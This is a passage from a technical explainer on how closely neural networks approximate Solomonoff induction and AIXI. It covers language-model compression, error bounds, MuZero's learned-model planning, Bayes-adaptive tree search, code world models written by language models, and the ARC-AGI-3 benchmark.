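| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. These are stronger tests of generality than the Wikipedia text, since language models usually train on Wikipedia. The small Transformer, also trained only on text, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Large models seem to find patterns in unfamiliar data that small ones miss.

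The comparison puts the ordinary compressors at some disadvantage, because every method worked on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes to suit the language models' limited context, and a compressor like gzip can find more repetition in a longer file. The percentages also exclude the model's size. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. Chinchilla predicts the data very well, but it is not a short description of the data, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description.

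Smaller models can compress well even when their own size is included in the compressed size. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these. Models with up to 20 million parameters beat standard compressors on the kinds of data they had trained on, but generally performed poorly on other kinds. The ability to compress unfamiliar data must therefore appear between these models and the billion-parameter ones, though the variety of the training data may matter as well as size.

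Neural networks also lead the Hutter Prize, which Hutter set up in 2006 to reward better compression of Wikipedia. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict one bit at a time. NNCP, a leading program on a similar benchmark, trains its network on the file while compressing it. This is closer to Solomonoff's setting, where the predictor learns from a single sequence as it arrives.

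### The case that pretraining approximates Solomonoff induction

Genewein and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining on internet data resembles training on random programs, because the data comes from a huge variety of processes and includes code, mathematics and literature. A mixture can strongly favour some programs over others and still be universal, so they regard such data as a heavily biased but approximately universal sample. They count today's large models among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far, though they add that the remaining gap is large and will never close entirely. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) goes further, claiming that large models make it possible to "bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff priors".

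The training method may also favor simple solutions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) studies networks trained with a penalty on parameter size. It proves that, as tasks become more complex, the best network under this penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best model under a prior of $2^{-K}$. But the proof assumes that training finds the global optimum. It also requires adjusting the penalty to the shortest possible encoding of the task, which depends on Kolmogorov complexity and is therefore incomputable in general.

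*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the inference that a network that compresses well is performing Solomonoff induction. A low log-loss does not establish that a network weighs programs by their length, because a predictor can compress well by exploiting statistical regularities alone. CTW, for example, compresses many files well, but its prior covers only suffix trees, and it cannot learn to count to 50 if its context is too short. Compression results show that a model has found regularities in the tested data, but not how well it would predict computable patterns in general.

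### Where networks depart from the ideal

A Transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each symbol it predicts, while Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that run for arbitrarily long between symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a naive network for their mixture would need as many layers as its programs have steps, up to 1,000. Some computations have shortcuts. For example, a Transformer can reproduce the result of running a machine with a fixed, finite memory for $T$ steps, using a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. Arbitrary programs may not have such shortcuts. A language model can partly get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new symbol gives it another pass through its layers.

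Networks can also fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on 1,024 symbols instead of the 256 used in training, the Transformers failed on both suffix trees and the algorithmic tasks. LSTMs did much better on the longer suffix-tree sequences, and CTW works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the Transformers failed because the numerical codes for later positions did not occur in training. The log-loss argument covers only the lengths that occur in training, whereas Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over an endless sequence. This matters for an agent that relies on its whole history, because that history will eventually grow longer than any sequence it trained on.

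The prior also depends on the network's training data. A finite collection of text omits most computable sources. The log-loss argument does not cover how the network will predict data from these sources, so its predictions there depend on its architecture. When a language model succeeds at an apparently new task, researchers often cannot tell whether the training data covered the task or the architecture helped the model generalise.

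Finally, a network has no explicit posterior, so no one can look up how much weight it gives to each source. Researchers can only check whether its predictions are consistent with one. If the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian's present prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions. After three heads, the ideal predictor in the coin example gives heads a probability of 4/5. After another toss, this rises to 5/6 or falls to 4/6, and

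$$\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac46=\tfrac45.$$

Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and others found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models, and reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss. That is correct, but real models never reach the minimum exactly, so the theory needs an extension before it can describe them.

### How much a small training error matters

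Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, supply part of that extension. Suppose that a network's average log-loss per sequence is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum. In an environment with prior weight $w$, they prove that the network's expected sum of squared prediction errors is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term resembles the bound for the exact mixture, $-\ln w$. The second is the price of imperfect training, and it can be very large in rare environments. For $\eta=0.01$, the bounds are:

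| Prior weight of the environment | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 6.9 | 22 |
| About one in a million ($2^{-20}$) | 13.9 | 11,520 |

Li and Teng also show that no proof could remove the second term. For example, a predictor could copy the mixture except after an opening string of bits that begins only one training sequence in a million. After that opening, it guesses 50–50 for the next 10,000 bits. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always produces this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, the predictor still guesses 50–50 for all 10,000 bits.

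The extra error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most $\eta\ln2$, or about 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do almost as well as the exact mixture on a broad benchmark and still fail badly in a particular environment. Developers can reduce this risk for an important kind of environment by including more of it in the training data. If it makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the penalty is of the order of $\eta/\lambda$, however rare it was originally. This helps only if the developers know in advance which environments will matter and training still comes equally close to the minimum.

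Even unlimited training could not give a fixed network all of Solomonoff's guarantees. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. For example, a program that includes a copy of the network could run it and always print the symbol to which the network gives the lowest probability. The network would be wrong every time, while the total error of Solomonoff's mixture would stay finite. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this conflict between computability and optimality to Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

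In practice, this matters less than the errors in rare environments. A program that defeats Chinchilla in this way would have to contain Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters, or some way to reconstruct them, so it could be over a trillion bits long. The environments in Li and Teng's theorem can be far simpler, and an agent may also reach them through its own choices. A network trained only to predict can also go wrong there by treating its own actions as evidence about the world.

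## How closely does MuZero-style planning resemble AIXI?

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, resembles AIXI in that it learns a model of its environment and uses that model to plan, in its case by tree search. It equalled the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without being given the rules, and it set a record on Atari video games. But it plans with a single neural model instead of AIXI's mixture of environment models, and that model does not predict observations.

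MuZero builds directly on AlphaZero (2018), which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero judged positions with a neural network, but its search used a perfect simulator of the rules to determine the result of each move, which moves were legal and when the game ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model. MuZero is still given the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

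### Three networks

MuZero's model has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, which is an array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a *policy*, which gives each action a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the future reward.

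MuZero looks three moves ahead by applying the representation function once and the dynamics function three times. It never produces an image of the future board or screen. The hidden state need not correspond to anything in the real game, as long as it leads to good predictions of rewards, values and policies.

The representation function receives only recent history. Its input is the last eight board positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess (to predict draws correctly), and the last 32 frames and actions in Atari.

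### Search with a learned policy and value

As in ρUCT, each MuZero simulation follows the existing tree, adds one node and updates the averages along its path. The two methods differ in how they choose actions inside the tree and in what they do when they reach a leaf.

At each node $s$, MuZero picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\bar Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

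Here $\bar Q$ is the average return rescaled to between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of visits, and $P$ is the probability from the learned policy. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly.

ρUCT tries every action at a node before it repeats any. With the 361 points of a Go board, that would use up nearly half of MuZero's 800 simulations on the first move alone. The learned policy lets MuZero skip most of them. Suppose a node has two actions, and the one that the policy prefers has an average of 0.6. If the policy gives the other action a probability of 10%, the search first tries it after about 40 visits. If the probability is 1%, that takes more than 2,000 visits, so a search with 800 simulations never tries it.

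At the edge of the tree, ρUCT continues with random actions to the horizon, while MuZero stops and uses a learned value. This avoids the problem that random rollouts caused in Extended Tiger, because the learned value estimates the reward the agent will get by acting as it normally does.

The learned value also extends the horizon far beyond the tree by estimating the rewards that come after it. In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision, so its tree can be at most 50 steps deep. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, 95% of the weight lies within the next 1,000 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW ignored all rewards more than 12 steps ahead.

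### Training on the results of the search

After a search, MuZero chooses an action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. It stores the search results along with the observations, actions and rewards. Training then takes a position from a stored game, runs the model forward for five steps with the actions that MuZero actually took, and compares the predictions with three targets:

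$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[\text{reward error}_k+\text{value error}_k+\text{policy error}_k\big]+c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The reward target is the observed reward. The policy target is the share of search visits each action received, so the network learns to approximate the search's result without searching. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position reached after them. The last term is a penalty on the size of the parameters $\theta$.

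A better policy and value function improve the next search, which then provides better targets for training them. Veness and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea in their experiment with learned rollouts.

### MuZero beside the AIXI equation

The table compares the parts of AIXI's equation with their counterparts in the two agents.

| AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the whole history | Counts from the whole history, with a limited context | A hidden state computed from recent observations |
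| Sum over all programs | Exact mixture over suffix trees | One set of networks |
| Shorter programs weigh more | Smaller trees weigh more | No prior; only a penalty on large parameters |
| Beliefs change with imagined percepts | Yes | No |
| Average over possible percepts | Sampled percepts | One predicted next state per action |
| Best action at every step | Search with a bonus for rarely tried actions | The same, with the bonus scaled by a learned policy |
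| Total reward up to the horizon | Rewards in the tree and a random rollout | Predicted rewards in the tree and a learned value |

The learned policy and value have no counterpart in AIXI, which has enough computing power to examine every future to the end.

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its search has no chance nodes. In Tiger, both possible sounds would lead to the same hidden state, so the search could not plan to choose a door based on the sound. The learned value can partly make up for this because it is estimated from real games, in which the agent heard the sounds and could respond to them.

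The learned value can include the benefit of learning facts that vary from game to game, such as the tiger's position, because the agent has seen many times how such information affects its reward. It doesn't include the benefit of learning the rules in the same way, because the agent learns each new rule only once. The search doesn't add this benefit either, because it treats the current model as correct. In the two-lever example, a MuZero agent whose model gave lever B a reward of 0 would have no reason to test it.

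MuZero therefore explores through randomness, as MC-AIXI-CTW did during its learning phase. If the search visited one action 40 times and another 10 times, MuZero initially picks the second with probability 20%. Late in Atari training, it raises the visit counts to the fourth power before sampling, which lowers the probability to 0.4%. In board games, it also adds random noise to the policy at the root of the search tree.

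### Models that predict values instead of observations

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a planner may not need a model of everything it observes. Value-based planning uses a model only to compute updates of the form

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under policy $\pi$, $v$ gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same result for every combination of the two.

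For example, an action might lead to state A or state B with equal probability, where A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to state C, worth 5, predicts the wrong state but the correct average value. If a new goal made C worth 0 but left the values of A and B unchanged, the model would give 0 when the correct answer was still 5. A value-equivalent model is therefore reliable only for the value functions it has to support, and may be useless for a new goal.

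Grimm and colleagues show that a value-equivalent model, which only has to produce correct value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions, can differ from the true model. With 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free parameters. Requiring correct updates for every policy and ten independent value functions can leave as many as 36,000 of them undetermined. It takes 100 independent value functions to make the true model the only solution. In two small grid problems and a pole-balancing task, value-equivalent models mostly led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small.

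Φ-AIXI-CTW similarly reduced what its model had to predict by replacing full observations with abstract states. MuZero goes further, and its model assigns no probability to observations at all. AIXI learns from every bit of every percept, because each program has to predict all of them. A mixture of models like MuZero's could learn only from rewards, because Bayes' rule could not use observations to change the models' weights.

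Value equivalence alone does not seem to explain MuZero's success. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations. The resulting model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of their results stayed the same.

A stochastic model would restore MuZero's chance nodes, but the training method does not carry over directly. MuZero's loss compares the value of a predicted state with a value from a real game. In the example above, the model that always predicts C has an average squared error of 25, because its prediction is always 5 away from the real value. The true model predicts 0 or 10 at random, independently of the real outcome, so half of its predictions are off by 10 and its average squared error is 50. Minimizing the loss would therefore select the model that always predicts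 C over the true model.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this bias affects the whole family of losses that includes MuZero's. They correct the bias in model learning by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting their variance. Learning the value function needs a separate loss, because MuZero's loss can give wrong values even with a perfect stochastic model. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step values in a stochastic environment, which helps explain why MuZero works in such environments. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

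### How much the planning contributes

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although it had to learn the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but when both systems had ten seconds, MuZero still performed as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator.

On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the model-free R2D2, the best earlier agent. More search helped much less than in Go, perhaps because the model was less accurate. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per decision and then levelled off. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, where it just followed its learned policy.

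Hamrick and colleagues tested each use of search separately in eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated control problems. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for training targets only) | 46.7% |
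| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, when it provides better targets and more useful experience. Search after training was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum.

Hamrick and colleagues found that deep search was seldom necessary, as in Veness and colleagues' experiments. Trees two steps deep performed nearly as well as full-depth trees in most tasks, and reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning. Most of their own environments were also nearly deterministic and fully observable, so the results are weak evidence about the partially observed environments that AIXI's history-based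 planning is meant for.

Planning did not make up for a lack of general knowledge either. Agents trained on a few mazes of a simplified Pacman improved only a little in new mazes when they searched with their learned model. Even with a perfect simulator, they performed far worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. The search depends on the learned policy and value estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations even when the model is right.

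### Learning from less experience

MuZero's Atari record required 20 billion frames of play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the latest networks to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames, it reached a median human-normalized score of 731%, while the best model-free agent in the comparison reached 431%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned each game from only two hours of play, or about 400,000 frames. On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games, it reached a mean of 190% and a median of 116% of the human score, and it beat the human player in 14 games. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

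These agents learn each game separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that covers all the games in the benchmark and reached 110% of the human score. The "mixture" is a set of neural modules that share the work of prediction, not a Bayesian average over hypotheses about the environment.

Agents in the Dreamer family improve a policy by practising inside their world model, instead of searching a tree before each action as MuZero does. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. It clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, using a hundredth of the data. Its world model has two billion parameters and predicts future video frames. Dreamer 4 is closer to AIXI than MuZero is in that it predicts observations, but it is further from AIXI's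 step-by-step look-ahead.

### Putting the mixture back

Some researchers have combined tree search with several models, so that the agent can choose actions that help it learn which one is right. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced an algorithm that did this before MuZero existed, called BAMCP. BAMCP starts each simulation by drawing a model at random according to the agent's current beliefs. It uses that model for the whole simulation and records the results in a tree of histories that all simulations share.

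BAMCP doesn't need to update its beliefs inside the tree. Suppose two models are equally likely, and one produces a percept with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In 1,000 simulations, about 450 reach the percept with the first model and 50 with the second. Below that point, about 90% of the simulations come from the first model, which is the weight Bayes' rule gives it. ρUCT gets the same effect by updating its context trees during each simulation.

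BAMCP's shared tree accounts for the benefit of finding out which model is right, but DynamicHedgeAIXI's separate plans do not. Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's value estimates converge to nearly the best value achievable under the agent's beliefs. In a standard maze test of exploration, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965, compared with 671 for the best competitor they ran themselves and 818 for the best published result.

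BAMCP needs a prior from which it can draw complete models, which is easy to provide for a small table of states but not for neural networks. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) approximates this prior with an *ensemble*, a set of networks that differ in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. The networks start with equal weight. The search then updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every imagined step, so networks that predicted the step well gain weight.

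The agent learned simulated robot movement from fixed datasets. Its average score over 12 tasks was 80.3, compared with 76.5 for the best rival method. In 10 of the 12 tasks, updating the weight given to each network made predictions more accurate than weighting the networks equally. In separate tests, this updating improved the agent's performance, and tree search improved it further. A MuZero variant adapted to fixed datasets did much worse than the other methods.

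The ensemble is still a poor substitute for AIXI's mixture. Its networks all learn from the same data, and they can all be wrong about situations the data don't cover. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the networks disagree about future value, and removing the penalty lowered average performance. This penalty discourages the agent from visiting uncertain situations, whereas AIXI visits them if it expects to learn something valuable.

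An agent that can gather new data may benefit from the opposite adjustment. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, estimate how uncertain the learned rewards and values are, pass this uncertainty back through the tree, and score each action by

$$\text{average return}+\beta\times\text{average uncertainty}.$$

The method was tested on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and the only large reward is in the far corner. In a grid with 40 rows, random actions reach the reward about once in a trillion attempts. Small penalties along the correct path also discourage the agent from following it. Ordinary AlphaZero failed on almost every attempt, even in the smallest grid, while AlphaZero and MuZero agents with the uncertainty bonus solved much larger grids. Agents that had a similar bonus but did not use uncertainty in their search needed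 far more experience.

The bonus also helped an AlphaZero agent write short programs when only a correct program earned a reward. For the harder of two tasks, the shortest known solution is one of about 16 million possible programs of its length, and the agent needed much less experience to find a correct program with the bonus than without it.

Someone has to choose the strength of this bonus, $\beta$, whereas AIXI needs no such setting. The bonus restores the tendency to explore, but it does not calculate how much the information is worth.

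### Shared recipe or approximation?

MuZero's method broadly resembles AIXI's. It learns from experience to predict the consequences of actions, looks ahead by alternating between actions and predicted consequences, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. The similarity is meaningful because many agents do none of this. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most work in reinforcement learning is model-free.

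No one has proved that MuZero approximates AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, computes an exact mixture over its model class, and its search converges to the best action under that mixture. More simulations can at best help MuZero find the best plan under its single learned model, and more data can only improve that model. Neither gives MuZero a mixture or makes its search account for the value of learning.

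The best argument for a closer connection is that some networks have learned to predict like Bayesian mixtures. If an agent like MuZero trained on many different environments and received a long history in each, its hidden state could come to represent beliefs about which environment the agent was in. Its learned value could then include the benefit of exploring, as learned values did in Mikulik and colleagues' lever tasks. But its search doesn't simulate percepts, so it could not revise those beliefs in response to them.

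## What do language models add to search?

MuZero starts each game with no knowledge at all, and its search did little to help it in unfamiliar mazes. A large language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, because its training text describes many games, websites and machines and includes large amounts of computer code. A search can use this knowledge in three ways:

- The language model *proposes actions*, so the search considers only a few sensible options.
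- The language model *simulates the environment* by describing in words what would follow an action.
- The language model *writes a program* that simulates the environment, and the search runs the program.

Writing programs comes closest to AIXI, whose hypotheses about the environment are also programs.

### Proposing actions and simulating results in text

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) is a well-known example of the first use. At each node of a Monte Carlo search tree, the language model generates several possible next steps, such as links to click in an online shop. The agent tries them in the real environment, the language model scores the results, and the search updates the averages along the path. The generated steps serve the same purpose as MuZero's learned policy. Since the method has no world model, it needs an environment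 where the agent can return to an earlier state and try a different step.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) removes that requirement by using the language model as the simulator too. In BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle, the model takes the current arrangement and a move, and writes the new arrangement. In a mathematics problem, an action is a step of reasoning, and the model predicts the conclusion that follows. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) explains that once a model can predict future states, a planning algorithm can explore many lines of reasoning without acting in the real environment.

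Both methods were designed around the language models of 2023. Newer models that have learned to reason at length often solve such problems without an explicit search tree. Researchers have continued to work on text simulation with more specialised models. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes one of these, WebWorld, which learned from over a million recorded interactions and can simulate more than 30 steps on the open web.

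Searching with a text simulator takes a lot of compute, because the language model must write a new description for every imagined step. A program can simulate those steps without calling the language model each time.

### A world model written in code

Consider again the button that gives a reward on every 50th press, which a context tree of depth 96 cannot learn. A few lines of Python describe it exactly:

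```python
def step(presses, action):
    if action != "press":
        return presses, 0
    presses = presses + 1
    reward = 1 if presses % 50 == 0 else 0
    return presses, reward
```

A *code world model* is a program like this one, usually much longer, that a language model writes and a planner runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent using one doesn't need to call the language model while it plans. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that code gives the same result every time it runs, so researchers can check the program by replaying its predictions and comparing them with what happened.

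Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used this approach at Google DeepMind to build an agent that works in five steps:

1. The agent plays five games with random moves and records everything that happens.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these records and the written rules. It writes Python functions for the effect of each move, the legal moves, the players' observations, the rewards and chance events such as dice rolls.
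3. The system turns every recorded move into *unit tests*, which are automatic checks that the program reproduces what happened.
4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the program and the error message and writes a corrected version. This continues until all tests pass or the system has used up its budget of 500 attempts.
5. The agent plays real opponents, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations in the finished program.

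The system keeps many versions of the program and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one to repair next. It favours versions that pass more tests or have been repaired less often. If repairs to a promising version keep failing, the system can go back to another.

### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten games. They invented four of them for the study, so Gemini could not have seen their code during training. In the five games without hidden information, the programs passed all the tests after an average of 2 to 17 calls to Gemini, depending on the game, and predicted more than 99.9% of new moves correctly. The clear failure was gin rummy, where the program got only about three quarters of new moves right even after 500 calls, probably because the game has complicated scoring rules.

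The opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves without a program, and a tree search that used the game's true code. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, draw or loss. Each result is out of 200 games, and the agent moved first in half of them.

| Game | Wins–draws–losses against Gemini | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Wins–draws–losses against search with the true code |
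|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Connect four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166–8–26 | 16 | 17–173–10 |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 68–14–118 | 16 | 51–16–133 |

The other three games have numerical payoffs. In a bargaining game, the agent averaged 8.9 points and Gemini averaged 4.0. In Leduc poker, the agent was about even with Gemini when it moved first and ahead when it moved second. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited almost every game.

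Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, but forfeits make this result less impressive. A player forfeits by making an illegal move, and players did not see a list of legal moves. Every win in backgammon and nearly every win in generalized chess was by forfeit. Those wins show that an explicit program helps an agent follow the rules, but they provide little evidence about planning. Connect four and generalized tic-tac-toe provide better evidence, because Gemini almost always played legal moves there and still lost.

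Lehrach and colleagues describe search with their agent's program and search with the true code as similarly good. This fits connect four but not backgammon, where their agent lost 185 of 200 games even though its program had predicted more than 99.9% of the test moves correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and connect four, but argues that accuracy on randomly played games does not show that a program is good enough to play with.

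### Planning with hidden cards

In a card game, the agent also has to guess what it can't see. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write an *inference function*, which takes a player's observations and generates a complete history that could have produced them. Each simulation starts from one such history.

Suppose a deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the agent holds the king. In some simulations the opponent has the jack, and in others the queen. All the simulations update the same tree, because the agent can't tell the two cases apart. BAMCP similarly drew a new environment model for each simulation and used one tree for all of them.

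The tests for an inference function check only that the invented history is possible, not that the function produces each history with the right probability. If the opponent's bets made the queen nine times as likely as the jack, a function that chose each card half the time would still pass. AIXI, by contrast, weighs every possibility by its probability.

In the main experiments, the recorded games revealed the hidden cards afterwards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a stricter version without this information. The inference function had to guess a history, and the program had to replay it and reproduce the observations the player had received. In the bargaining game, the share of new observations that passed this check fell from 100% to 67%. The agent still beat or matched Gemini in most games. This version is the better comparison with AIXI, which never sees its environment's hidden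 state.

### WorldCoder, PoE-World and later systems

Lehrach and colleagues built on WorldCoder, an agent that Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024. WorldCoder learns from its own interaction instead of a fixed set of recorded games, and revises its Python program when the program contradicts its observations. According to *Agentic World Modeling*, it can also adapt to a new environment by editing its existing code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose among possible edits to the program. Lehrach and colleagues mainly added games with opponents, chance and hidden information.

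All of these systems look for a single program that describes the whole environment. *PoE-World* (2025) argues that this is why WorldCoder struggles beyond simple grid worlds, and instead combines many small programs, each describing part of what happens. It multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, a method called a *product of experts*.

Suppose one program predicts that a ball will bounce with probability 0.9, and another describes something unrelated and gives bouncing a probability of 0.5. The product is

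$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9,$$

so the irrelevant program has no effect. A mixture with equal weights would give 0.7. Multiplying therefore suits programs that each cover one part of the environment. PoE-World used this method to build models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from short demonstrations.

PoE-World's many programs together form one explanation of what the agent observes. PoE-World is therefore not a version of AIXI's mixture, in which each program is a rival explanation of everything the agent observes.

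*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to teach small language models to write code world models. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the rules of a virtual world as a program, and a neural network turns the program's state into video. Planning takes little computation once a program exists, but according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), repeatedly writing and repairing programs can take a lot.

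### How code world models differ from AIXI's mixture

Filtering programs with unit tests resembles how AIXI learns, which is by excluding every program whose output contradicts the history, but the two methods treat the programs that pass differently.

Suppose an agent has pressed the button 160 times and received rewards on presses 50, 100 and 150. The program above passes every test, but so does one that lists those three presses and never gives another reward. AIXI would keep both. If the list made the second program 20 bits longer, AIXI would give it about a millionth of the first one's weight. A code-world-model agent keeps whichever program it finds first. Lehrach and colleagues ran the writing process five times for each game, but picked one of the resulting programs at random for each match instead of averaging over them.

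An agent with only one program finds no value in testing the rules, like the agent in the two-lever example that kept only the more likely model. Lehrach and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agent the rules in advance and collecting its data through random play. They name active learning during play as a goal for later work.

Language models also have a different prior from AIXI. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, while a language model gives more weight to programs that resemble its training data, which consists largely of code that people wrote. The language model's prior makes the search for a program feasible. AIXItl is already impractical with a 100-bit limit on program length, whereas Gemini wrote a correct connect four program, which takes thousands of bits, in two calls.

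The disadvantage is that a language model may rarely generate a rule that is short but strange. A universal mixture would still give that rule some weight, but if the language model has a one-in-a-billion chance of generating it, a system that makes at most 500 attempts will almost never find it.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of unknown environments

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest current test of what AIXI is meant to do, because its games come without instructions. An agent has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

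The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. For each completed level, it is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Exploration therefore has a price, as it does for AIXI, and thinking costs nothing.

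At first, no leading model could do this. The best score reported at release was 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from the previous record of 7.8%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on games that are not public.

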